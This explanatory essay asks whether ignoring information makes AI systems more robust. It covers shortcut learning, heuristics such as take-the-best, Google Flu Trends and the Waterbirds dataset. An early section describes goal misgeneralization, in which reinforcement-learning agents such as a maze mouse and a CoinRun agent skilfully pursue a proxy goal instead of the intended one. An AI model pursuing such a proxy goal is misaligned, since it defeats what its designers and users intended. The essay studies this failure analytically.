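# Does selective ignorance make AI systems more robust or more prone to goal misgeneralization?

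## What it means for a system to ignore information

Selective ignorance means using only part of the available information, and every decision rule does this to some extent. A doctor checking for a broken wrist may have blood results on the screen but look only at the X-ray. The diagnosis is no worse for this, because cholesterol has no bearing on whether the wrist is broken. A student who has noticed that the longest option on one teacher's multiple-choice exams is usually right can also ignore most of the page, including the questions, but will get good marks only while that teacher sets the exam.

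Designers of AI systems would like them to resemble the doctor. Psychologists who study simple decision rules have found cases where a rule predicts better with less information, which suggests that ignoring some information can make a system more robust. But machine learning researchers keep finding trained systems that ignore what their designers wanted them to learn. This matters more when a system acts in the world, because it can then skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

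### Cues, shortcuts and proxy goals

A cue is any piece of information that a system could use to predict or choose, such as a word, a background colour, or last week's figure. Relevance filtering means ignoring cues whose loss does no harm in the situations that matter, as the doctor does. A spurious cue, such as the length of the exam options, goes with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many spurious cues to the way people collect data, which can leave a dataset so small that several explanations fit it equally well, or dominated by one group of examples.

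*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital let it guess reasonably well. The move to a new hospital is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later.

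A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious cue and scores well in training. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout accurately, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) also fit the training pictures, so testing on pictures from the same source cannot reveal which rule the network learned.

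*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part lacks, but after deployment it adds nothing. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape already determines the answer there and position adds nothing even in training. It can also exclude a cue that becomes misleading, because a cue that is usually wrong still carries information. The looser wording above covers all of these cases. Researchers have not settled on one definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out.

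A system that acts may learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended goal of finding the cheese, but different behaviour elsewhere. A maze with the cheese in another place is a conflict case, where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

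A mouse shows goal misgeneralization if it runs an unfamiliar maze expertly but goes past the cheese and into an empty corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for agents that keep their capabilities in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, which excludes agents that stop doing anything sensible. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the mouse wants anything.

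Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the damage as regret, which is how much less a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns in a situation than the best possible policy would. If the best route through a maze earns 0.9 and the mouse in the corner earns nothing, the regret is 0.9. When the cheese is in its usual corner, the regret is zero, so training only on such mazes does nothing to discourage the corner-seeking habit.

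Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what the designers intend. The mouse is rewarded only for cheese. The paper's example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that was rewarded only for getting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

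### Three ways of ignoring a cue

"The system ignores the cue" can mean that the system never receives the cue, that it receives the cue but doesn't encode it in its internal states, or that it encodes the cue but the encoding doesn't affect its output.

The simplest way to make a system ignore a cue is to withhold it, which is what anti-discrimination rules aim to do. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) considers the demand that employers leave an applicant's sex out of the evidence. He argues that employers lose nothing by doing so if they assess the properties that directly affect job performance, because knowing the applicant's sex then adds no relevant information. The argument depends on that condition, so a designer who withholds a cue from a system also needs to check whether the remaining cues cover what matters.

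It is harder to tell from a network's behaviour whether it encodes a cue it receives. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to sort pictures by shape, texture or colour, then trained a simple decoder to read each feature from the network's internal activity. Training made the relevant feature easier to read and the irrelevant ones harder, but the irrelevant ones stayed readable above chance, so the networks had only partly discarded them. The networks also partly discarded useful information. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers shape became less readable than before training.

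A model may not use a cue even if the cue can be decoded from its internal states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model, by erasing a property from its internal states and checking whether it still predicted words correctly. A decoder could identify the start of phrases from those states with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after they erased this information. It fell to 62% when they erased coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), but only to 90% when they erased the same number of random directions. The final prediction step therefore did not need the information about phrase boundaries, though Elazar and colleagues allow that earlier layers may already have used it.

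The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses can matter much more in medicine than in word prediction. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model. Its answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45%. A simple decoder reading the model's internal states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time.

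That second figure probably overstates how much information about the hazards the model holds. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and 132 of the 144 hazards come from that half, while most of the harmless cases are real patient messages. A decoder that recognised only the source of a case would score about 83% on the same measure, so the study's decoder may have been using that shortcut. Still, 83% is well short of 98%, and the model seems to have left some information about the hazards unused. Getting the model to use it was difficult. The best of the four methods that Basu and colleagues tried recovered 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections.

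*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 33 positions in which an agent failed, including cases where it chose a move that a wall blocked. When asked about the walls in those positions, the model answered correctly 94% of the time. However, the questions required a separate run of the model, so a correct answer does not prove that the information was present when the agent chose its move.

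### Why free information should not hurt

The case against ignoring useful information is old. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out a requirement of total evidence, which says to use all the relevant evidence available when judging how probable a claim is. A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should obey it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact together with everything else the bettor knows. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, and Ayer wanted to know why the bettor should use the better-informed one.

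The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an ideal reasoner, offered a free observation before making a choice, can never expect to do worse by taking it. (Torsell finds forerunners in Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.) Write *u(a,h)* for the payoff of act *a* when hypothesis *h* is true, and *P(h,e)* for the probability that *h* is true and the observation comes out as *e*. Then

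$$\sum_{e}\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h,e)\,u(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h)\,u(a,h)$$

On the left, the reasoner picks the best act for each possible observation. On the right, the reasoner picks a single act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because the reasoner could always pick that same act whatever the observation. Wheeler quotes Savage on this point in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Any gain comes entirely from observations that change the choice.

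Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize people's total after-tax income and can either impose one tax scheme on the whole United States or choose the best scheme for each state. Choosing state by state cannot lower the total, since the government can still choose the same scheme everywhere. They also stress that the theorem guarantees gains only in expectation, and by the reasoner's own prior beliefs, so a racing tip can be worth hearing and still turn out to be wrong.

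Using a cue can make a system less accurate if the system is wrong about how reliable the cue is. Suppose a system must guess which of two equally likely states holds. Without any information, it is right 50% of the time. If it follows a cue that matches the true state 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time. But if the cue's reliability falls to 30% and the system keeps following it, its accuracy also falls to 30%, while a system that ignores the cue is still right 50% of the time.

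This example is consistent with Good's theorem, because a reasoner who knew about the change would bet against the cue and be right 70% of the time. The harm comes from an out-of-date belief about the cue. The example also doesn't show that ignoring the cue is safer in general. If a share *q* of later cases come from the changed conditions, trusting the cue succeeds in 0.8 − 0.5*q* of all later cases, which is better than guessing until *q* passes 60%.

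### Where the guarantee runs out

Schurz's reconstruction of the proof assumes reliable estimates of the probabilities. This is a strong assumption for a system that has to learn from examples, and it can fail in several ways.

The system's model of its cues may be wrong. Suppose it receives the same cue, which is right 80% of the time, through two channels and treats the readings as independent. It will then put the probability of the state they indicate at 94%, and accept bets that lose money on average because the true probability is 80%. If one channel were cut off, its estimate would be correct.

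Ignoring information can help a system that has little training data. With five training examples, a worthless yes-or-no cue has a one in 32 chance of matching the right answer every time, so about three in a hundred such cues will look perfect. An ideal reasoner would discount them, but a learner that trusts any cue that fits the training data would do better never to see them.

Conditions may also change, as they did when the cue fell from 80% to 30%. In each of these situations the system can still ignore the cue, as Savage said, but that option helps little if the system cannot detect when to use it.

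Good also sets aside the effort and expense of collecting and using evidence. According to *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, many statistical procedures used in practice leave out part of the experimental evidence because using all of it is too unwieldy.

There are exceptions even for reasoners without these handicaps. Wheeler describes a two-player game in which both players earn 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns it and the other knows this, the other plays defensively and the informed player earns at most 1.5. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample involves only one person, who glances at an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of 60 positions. The person can narrow the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the candidates are 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The glance therefore favours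 "even" whenever the true position is odd and "odd" whenever it is even, so anyone who bets on it will lose. This counterexample is contested because it depends on a disputed account of what a person learns from an inexact look.

Learning systems rarely have a correct model, ample data and a stable world, but it does not follow that they should ignore more than an ideal reasoner does, because a shortcut is also a form of selective ignorance. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was ignoring shape. If it had ignored position and used shape, it could have scored just as well in training and still worked when the shapes moved. Neither the amount of information left out nor the training score distinguishes the two rules, and it is not obvious what would, other than moving the shapes and checking the results.

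## Simple rules against fuller models: city sizes and flu forecasts

Simple decision rules, which psychologists call heuristics, make selective ignorance easy to study because it is easy to see exactly what they leave out. A baseball player can catch a ball that is already high in the air by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating the effects of speed, spin or wind. The same rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, calls a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of its environment. By that standard, the catching rule is rational only once the ball is high in the air.

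Researchers long assumed that people use heuristics to save effort and lose accuracy as a result. In *Homo Heuristicus*, a 2009 review of the field, Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that there is often no such loss. They describe less-is-more effects, in which extra information makes predictions worse even when it takes no effort to gather or use. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideal reasoner, so a real less-is-more effect must come from some handicap, such as too little data or a changing world. The studies of city sizes mostly concern too little data, and the flu forecasts concern a changing world.

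### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two objects scores higher on something, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The cues are yes-or-no facts, for instance whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. The rule has three parts:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that one object has and the other lacks.
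3. Decision rule: choose the object that has it.

The validity of a cue is its success rate on the pairs it can separate:

$$v_i=\frac{\text{number of correct inferences using cue } i}{\text{number of possible inferences using cue } i}$$

Suppose exactly one city has a top-league soccer team in 50 of the pairs seen so far, and that city is the larger one in 40 of them. The validity of the soccer cue is then 0.8. If neither of two new cities has a team, the rule moves on to the next cue, such as whether the city is a state capital. If only the first city is a capital, the rule picks that city and stops, without using later cues such as whether either city has a university.

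Tallying uses every cue and picks the object that more of them favour. It is simpler than take-the-best in that it counts weak and strong cues equally. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, also uses every cue, but it gives them the weights that best fit the known cases. These weights account for overlap between cues. If big cities tend to have both a soccer team and a university, regression gives the two cues less combined weight than if they were independent. Take-the-best and tallying both ignore overlap.

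### The 20 datasets

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that weighting all predictors equally could predict almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Distinguished colleagues told Dawes this was impossible. The comparison was flawed because the researchers tested regression on fresh cases but did not put equal weighting to the same test.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They assembled 20 datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted the methods to part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. On average, take-the-best was right in 71% of the test comparisons, tallying in 69% and regression in 68%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two looked up 7.7. Regression did best on the data used for fitting.

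A three-point lead is small, but it surprised people. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists predicted that take-the-best would trail regression by 5 to 10 points, and nobody predicted it would lead.

Regression may just be a weak method to compare against. In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger ones, again on city populations. They used a small neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its resemblance to stored examples, and C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the training sample was no more than 40% of the cities, but did worse with larger samples. Brighton later pointed out that this test scored the methods on all the cities, including those in the training sample, and so rewarded memorising. When he scored them only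 on cities outside the training sample, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size. It also beat CART, another program that learns decision trees, and the pattern held in most of the 20 datasets.

In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer show results for four of these tasks: city populations, house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best led at most sample sizes in all four. Brighton and Gigerenzer add that take-the-best is bound to do badly in some environments and against some competitors.

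The most informative comparison was with a slightly altered version of take-the-best. The ordinary version calculates each cue's validity separately. The altered version, which researchers call greedy, picks the most valid cue first, then recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that the first cue failed to separate, and so on down the list. This partly accounts for overlap between cues, and the greedy version fits known data better. On new cities, however, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the decision trees and the other complex methods. The two versions differ only in how they order the cues, so the ordinary version's advantage on this task must come from ignoring the overlap.

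### When the later cues can be skipped

Whether take-the-best loses anything by stopping early depends on the weights of the later cues. Suppose there are three cues, and a city's true size is the sum of the weights of the cues it has.

If the three cues have weights 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined, 4 to 3, and the second outweighs the third. The city that wins on the first cue that separates a pair therefore has the higher total. This means take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up all the weighted cues, for every pair of cities. Ignoring the later cues is a pure case of relevance filtering. They still carry information about how big a city is, but once an earlier cue has separated the pair, they can't change which city is bigger.

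Now let the weights be 3, 2 and 2. City A has only the first cue, and city B has only the other two. A's total is 3 and B's is 4, but take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks A. More data will not help, because the rule still stops before reaching the cues that would correct it. How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur. If each city has an independent 50% chance of having each cue, such pairs make up one comparison in 32. They would be much more common in a country where cities with the first cue usually lacked the other two.

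Tallying gets that pair right, since two cues beat one. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 it would get the same pair wrong.

Weights such as 4, 2 and 1 are called noncompensatory, because the later cues together cannot outweigh an earlier one. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a proof by Martignon and Hoffrage that take-the-best agrees with any weighted sum that ranks the cues in the same order and gives each cue at least as much weight as all the later cues combined.

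### Bias and variance

That result explains how take-the-best can equal a model that already has the right weights. It doesn't explain how take-the-best can beat regression, which is free to find those same weights. For this Gigerenzer and Brighton turn to a standard way of splitting up prediction error. Imagine drawing many samples from the same population and fitting a method to each. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted predictions. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Then

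$$\text{total error}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

where noise is the part that no method could predict.

They illustrate this with an invented town whose temperature follows a known cubic curve over the year. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted curves of increasing flexibility. Straight lines and parabolas are biased here because they cannot match a cubic. A polynomial of degree 10 is unbiased, yet it predicted new readings worse than the parabola did. It also fitted the noise in each sample, so its shape varied considerably from one sample to the next.

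The same reasoning applies to the cities. The cues are correlated, with coefficients between −0.25 and 0.54, so a method that ignores the correlations leaves out real information. But estimating them from a few dozen cities introduces more error than it removes. Less-is-more effects should therefore be most common when data are scarce or noisy, because variance then makes up most of the error.

Take-the-best can lose to its greedy version even where it is unbiased. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two in two artificial environments, both of which left take-the-best free of bias. In one, every cue was as closely related to the answer as it could be, though some cues separated more pairs than others, and take-the-best won. In the other, the cues were uncorrelated and had a noncompensatory pattern, like the 4, 2, 1 example. Take-the-best lost there, although those conditions look ideal for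 it. In both environments, nearly all of the difference between the methods came from variance.

The 4, 2, 1 example suggests how this can happen. With eight cities, one for each combination of the three cues, the validities of the cues across all pairs are 1, 0.75 and 0.625. The last two are close together, so it is easy to get their order wrong when estimating them from a small sample. The greedy version compares them only on pairs that tie on the first cue, where their validities are 1 and 0.75. Because the second cue is always right on those pairs, a mistake in the order is less likely. The extra calculation makes the ordering more reliable here, although it made it less reliable with the real cities.

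A simple or unbiased rule can still predict poorly, because its accuracy also depends on the environment and the sample size.

### The objection that down-weighting beats ignoring

Variance shrinks as data accumulate, so a simple rule's advantage should fade. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) shows this with the house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100.

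Their main objection is that heuristics never owed their success to ignoring information. They argue that it only looked that way because heuristics were compared with ordinary regression, which relies too heavily on its data. Bayesian inference can rely less on the data. The reasoner starts with a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing the data, and revises it as the data come in. The stronger the prior, the more evidence it takes to change it.

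A method called ridge regression shows how this works for cue weights. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *X* holds the cues, *y* holds the outcomes and *θ* sets the strength of the prior. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. When *θ* is zero, this is ordinary regression. As *θ* grows, the weights shrink towards zero.

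Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known in advance, so that, for example, a higher league position never counts against a team. They prove that as the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink and the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two objects, since halving every weight changes no decision. In the limit, the model becomes tallying, which gives every cue the same weight whatever the data are. A second model has a prior that suppresses only the information about overlap between cues. This model becomes take-the-best when the prior is taken to its limit and combined with a rule that follows the strongest single cue.

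Each heuristic is therefore one end of a scale with regression at the other, and the models in between use all the information but give some of it less weight. Parpart and colleagues tested both scales on the same 20 datasets, and an intermediate prior predicted best in all 20. With the first model, this held at every training sample size. Regression also did better than tallying in that test. It had done worse in the earlier studies, where it had to learn each cue's direction from the data and could get it wrong.

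This is strong evidence against the claim that discarding information is the best policy, at least on these problems. The result is harder to apply in practice, because the simulations showed where accuracy peaked by trying the whole range of priors on the test comparisons, while a forecaster has to choose the prior's strength beforehand. A forecaster can hold back some of the data and choose the strength that predicts it best, but this works only if the future resembles the held-back data.

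The heuristics researcher Gigerenzer answers arguments of this kind by saying that the Bayesian standard of rationality applies only in what L. J. Savage called a small world, where one can list every possible state and consequence in advance. Savage gave planning a picnic and playing chess as cases outside a small world. A picnic can go wrong in ways nobody thought to list, and chess has too many sequences of moves to check. In such cases there is no known correct prior, so the guarantee that more information helps does not apply.

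In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) object that Parpart and colleagues' analysis covers only some basic heuristics in simplistic domains and makes strong assumptions about what the reasoner knows of the possible states and outcomes. They also argue more broadly that such accounts fail to explain less-is-more effects under uncertainty, citing Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer's *Fast-and-frugal heuristics* (2025), an overview of when heuristics perform well and of common misconceptions about them.

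These replies don't change the result on the 20 datasets. Heuristics researchers had used the same datasets to make their own case, so dismissing them as too simple would also weaken that case. The intermediate models predicted better on these datasets, and that finding doesn't depend on a theory of rationality. The point about small worlds is stronger for problems where the future differs from the past, but the 20 datasets can't test that, because the training and test cases in each came from the same collection.

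### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends was Google's attempt to measure flu in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, the proportion of doctor visits that are flu-related, each Friday for the week before. Search data are available immediately, so Google hoped to estimate the current week's figure without waiting.

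*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear formula, using data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 to 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But correlation doesn't measure how close forecasts are to outcomes. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. In 2009 the system missed the swine flu outbreak.

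Google responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the updated system overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google updated the system again in 2013 and 2014, then shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's:

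$$p_t=o_{t-1}$$

Here *p* is the prediction, *o* is the official figure and *t* is the week. The rule has no parameters to estimate. From March 2007 to August 2015, the whole period for which Google's estimates exist, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten regions that the CDC monitors. Google's average error was still 0.38 when the period before the 2009 update was excluded.

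One reason the search terms stopped working is that the training data came from years when flu was high in winter and low in summer. A search term that rises just because it is winter would fit such data well but be useless in the summer of 2009, when Google Flu Trends underestimated the swine flu. Another reason is that healthy people also look up flu when it is in the news. As more of them search for symptoms, the same number of searches means less illness, but the formula still gives those searches their old weight. The previous section described the same problem, in which a system kept following a cue as its reliability fell.

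The errors fit this account. The first two versions got worse the longer they were in use, while the recency heuristic's error stayed fairly constant, as we would expect if the link between searches and illness was drifting. But Google never published the search terms, so no outsider can say which terms failed or why.

Both forecasts were selectively ignorant. The recency heuristic used no search data, and Google's original formula left out last week's official count, which turned out to be the better predictor. But using a single number doesn't by itself make a forecast accurate. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted each week from the same week a year earlier, that rule also missed the swine flu, and its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's.

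### The check with first-release figures

The CDC revises its figures after publishing them. The main comparison used the final versions, but someone applying the recency heuristic on a Friday would have had only the first release. After Kandula and Shaman pointed out the revisions, Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first-release figures. They also included a two-parameter linear regression, updated weekly, whose only input was last week's figure.

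| Forecast | Mean error (percentage points) | Mean percentage error | Median error relative to the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's figure | 0.27 | 13% | 1.00 |
| Two-parameter regression | 0.24 | 12% | 1.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.42 | 20% | 1.62 |
| Always predict zero | 1.94 | 100% | 13.60 |

The regression now beats the heuristic on mean error, by 0.24 to 0.27. But the last column shows that in the median week, the regression's error was 1.2 times the heuristic's. These figures suggest that the heuristic was more accurate in ordinary weeks and that the regression avoided some of the larger errors. A plausible reason is that a regression can partly discount a noisy first report, while a rule that copies the report copies all of its noise too.

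The errors are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.20 and 0.38, because first-release figures are missing for most of the summer and early autumn in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Still, Google Flu Trends did worse than both other methods on every measure, which is strong evidence that last week's figure beat the searches. There is much weaker evidence that a rule with no parameters beats a fitted one. The regression did slightly better, which is consistent with what Parpart and colleagues found on the 20 datasets.

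### Simplicity or adaptability?

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepts the result but argues that the recency heuristic did well because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. A model that always predicts the long-run average is just as simple but generally useless for data of this kind.

Her argument concerns a sudden change in the average. Suppose the weekly figures scatter around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*², and the mean jumps to *μ*\* without the forecaster noticing. A model built around the old mean will be off by *μ*\* − *μ* on average every week until someone updates it. The recency heuristic makes that error only in the first week, because the figure it copies the next week already reflects the new mean.

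But the recency heuristic's forecast includes the noise in last week's figure, and this week's figure has noise of its own, so the variance of the error doubles. The expected squared error is 2*σ*² for the heuristic (after the first week) and *σ*² + (*μ*\* − *μ*)² for the model with the old mean. The heuristic is therefore more accurate on average if the jump is larger than *σ*, the usual scatter, and less accurate if it is smaller. If the mean doesn't change, the heuristic's expected squared error is twice that of a model that knows the mean.

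The heuristic also does badly when the figures keep moving in one direction. Castle points out that it cannot forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, a forecast that repeats last week's figure will always be half the true number.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tested whether adding the latest trend would help. The prediction becomes

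$$p_t=o_{t-1}+a\,(o_{t-1}-o_{t-2})$$

where *a* sets how much of last week's change to carry forward. Setting *a* to 0 gives the recency heuristic, and setting it to 1 assumes that the figure will change by as much as it did last week. They also tried an intermediate value of 0.44, which they had estimated from the years before the test period. Using the trend lowered the mean error only slightly, and on percentage error the plain recency heuristic did better than the version that carries the whole trend forward. So for American flu in those years, the trend was a cue that one could ignore at little cost. That would not hold for cases that double every week, where carrying the whole trend forward would cut the shortfall from a half to a quarter.

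Castle and the heuristics researchers also disagree about overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of a sample as if they were lasting patterns. Castle thinks strict statistical tests can prevent it. If a researcher starts with 10,000 candidate variables and keeps only those that pass a test with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, about one irrelevant variable will slip through. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that Google Flu Trends failed even though its designers cut 50 million queries down to 45 variables. Both may be right, because a strict test screens out variables that match the data by luck, but not a search term that really did go with flu from 2003 to 2007 and then stopped.

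Searches may still have carried useful information despite Google's failure. Castle cites 2009 work by Doornik, who found that searches for "cough" and "high fever" were associated with a higher share of flu visits and searches for "school holidays" with a lower one. A model that used last week's figure and gave the searches a modest weight might have done better than either forecast alone.

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, think the comparison is too narrow to support general conclusions. It covers one time series, gives forecasts without a range of uncertainty, and leaves out the standard epidemiological models, which track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. They also point to flu forecasts that combined several models and were more accurate than the individual models. Averaging helps because one model's overestimates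 can cancel another's underestimates.

Some evidence beyond flu also favors relying on recent data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule managers use, which predicts that past customers will buy again if they have bought something in the last nine months and won't otherwise. At an airline this rule was wrong for 23% of customers, compared with 27% for a statistical model fitted to purchase histories. At a clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD shop the two methods tied. Gigerenzer co-authored a study of 60 datasets on repeated events, such as purchases and hospital stays, in which a similar rule predicted more accurately than logistic regression and random forests (large collections of decision trees).

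Ben Taieb and Taylor also question how widely the bias–variance account applies. A large neural network can fit its training data exactly and still predict new cases well, sometimes better than a smaller network, although the account suggests that a method with many adjustable parameters will overfit. Researchers call this double descent, because error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Ben Taieb and Taylor knew of no study of what it means for forecasting. Double descent means that the argument for take-the-best, which rests on small samples and the variance of fitted weights, may not hold for large networks. More data from the same years would also not have fixed a formula that assumed people wouldn't search for flu out of curiosity.

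## Image classifiers that read the background instead of the object

Google's flu formula relied on searches that had correlated with flu in the years it was fitted to, and large neural networks can make the same kind of mistake. The best-studied example is a network that relies on the background of a photograph. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes cases from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of ImageNet's butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the fish, so a network can score well on them by recognising flowers and fishermen.

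### The Waterbirds dataset

In ordinary photographs it is hard to tell whether a network responds to the object or to its surroundings, because the two usually appear together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds they chose. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The other images are conflict cases, in which the background suggests the wrong answer.

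| Training images | Forest background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) and wrong on all 240 where the bird and background conflict. Its average accuracy is high even though it has not learned to tell the birds apart.

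Worst-group accuracy exposes this. It is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;(\text{accuracy on group } g)$$

Here the groups *g* are the four cells of the table. The background reader scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. A classifier that ignored the background and recognised either kind of bird 90% of the time would score 90% on both measures. The background reader would be more accurate than this classifier on new pictures like the training ones, but less accurate if more than 10% of the pictures were conflict cases.

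The test images show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues average the four groups' accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training images, so the result describes performance on pictures like those in training. On a plain average over the test images, a classifier that used only the background would score only 50%.

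Real networks fall between these extremes. With standard training, which minimises the average error over all the training images, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group. In another run, they trained the network for longer, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds in forests. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. The network probably memorised the rare images, which is easy with only 56 of them. So even a perfect training score in every group does not show that a network has learned to recognise the birds.

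### Why training favours the background

Ye and colleagues describe a simplicity bias in neural networks, which tend to rely on simple patterns, such as a background, rather than intricate ones, such as the meaning of an object, even when both predict the answer equally well. A forest differs from a lake in colour and texture across most of the picture, which is a simpler pattern than the details that distinguish a gull from a landbird and change with the bird's pose.

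Networks also tend to learn the simple pattern first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports an experiment with coloured digits in which a network quickly learned to use colour and only later the digit itself. Random noise in the images strengthened the network's reliance on colour, though the noise carried no information about the answer. Training on smaller batches of images weakened that reliance.

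Once a network has learned the easy cue, it has less reason to learn anything else. Training corrects the network after each batch, and with the usual loss function for a two-way choice, the size of the correction from one example is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where *m*, the margin, measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. An undecided network has a margin of 0, which gives 0.5. At a margin of 5 the figure is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. So when the background already yields confident, correct answers on 95% of the images, those images do very little to teach the network about birds. That leaves the conflict cases, and the network can memorise those.

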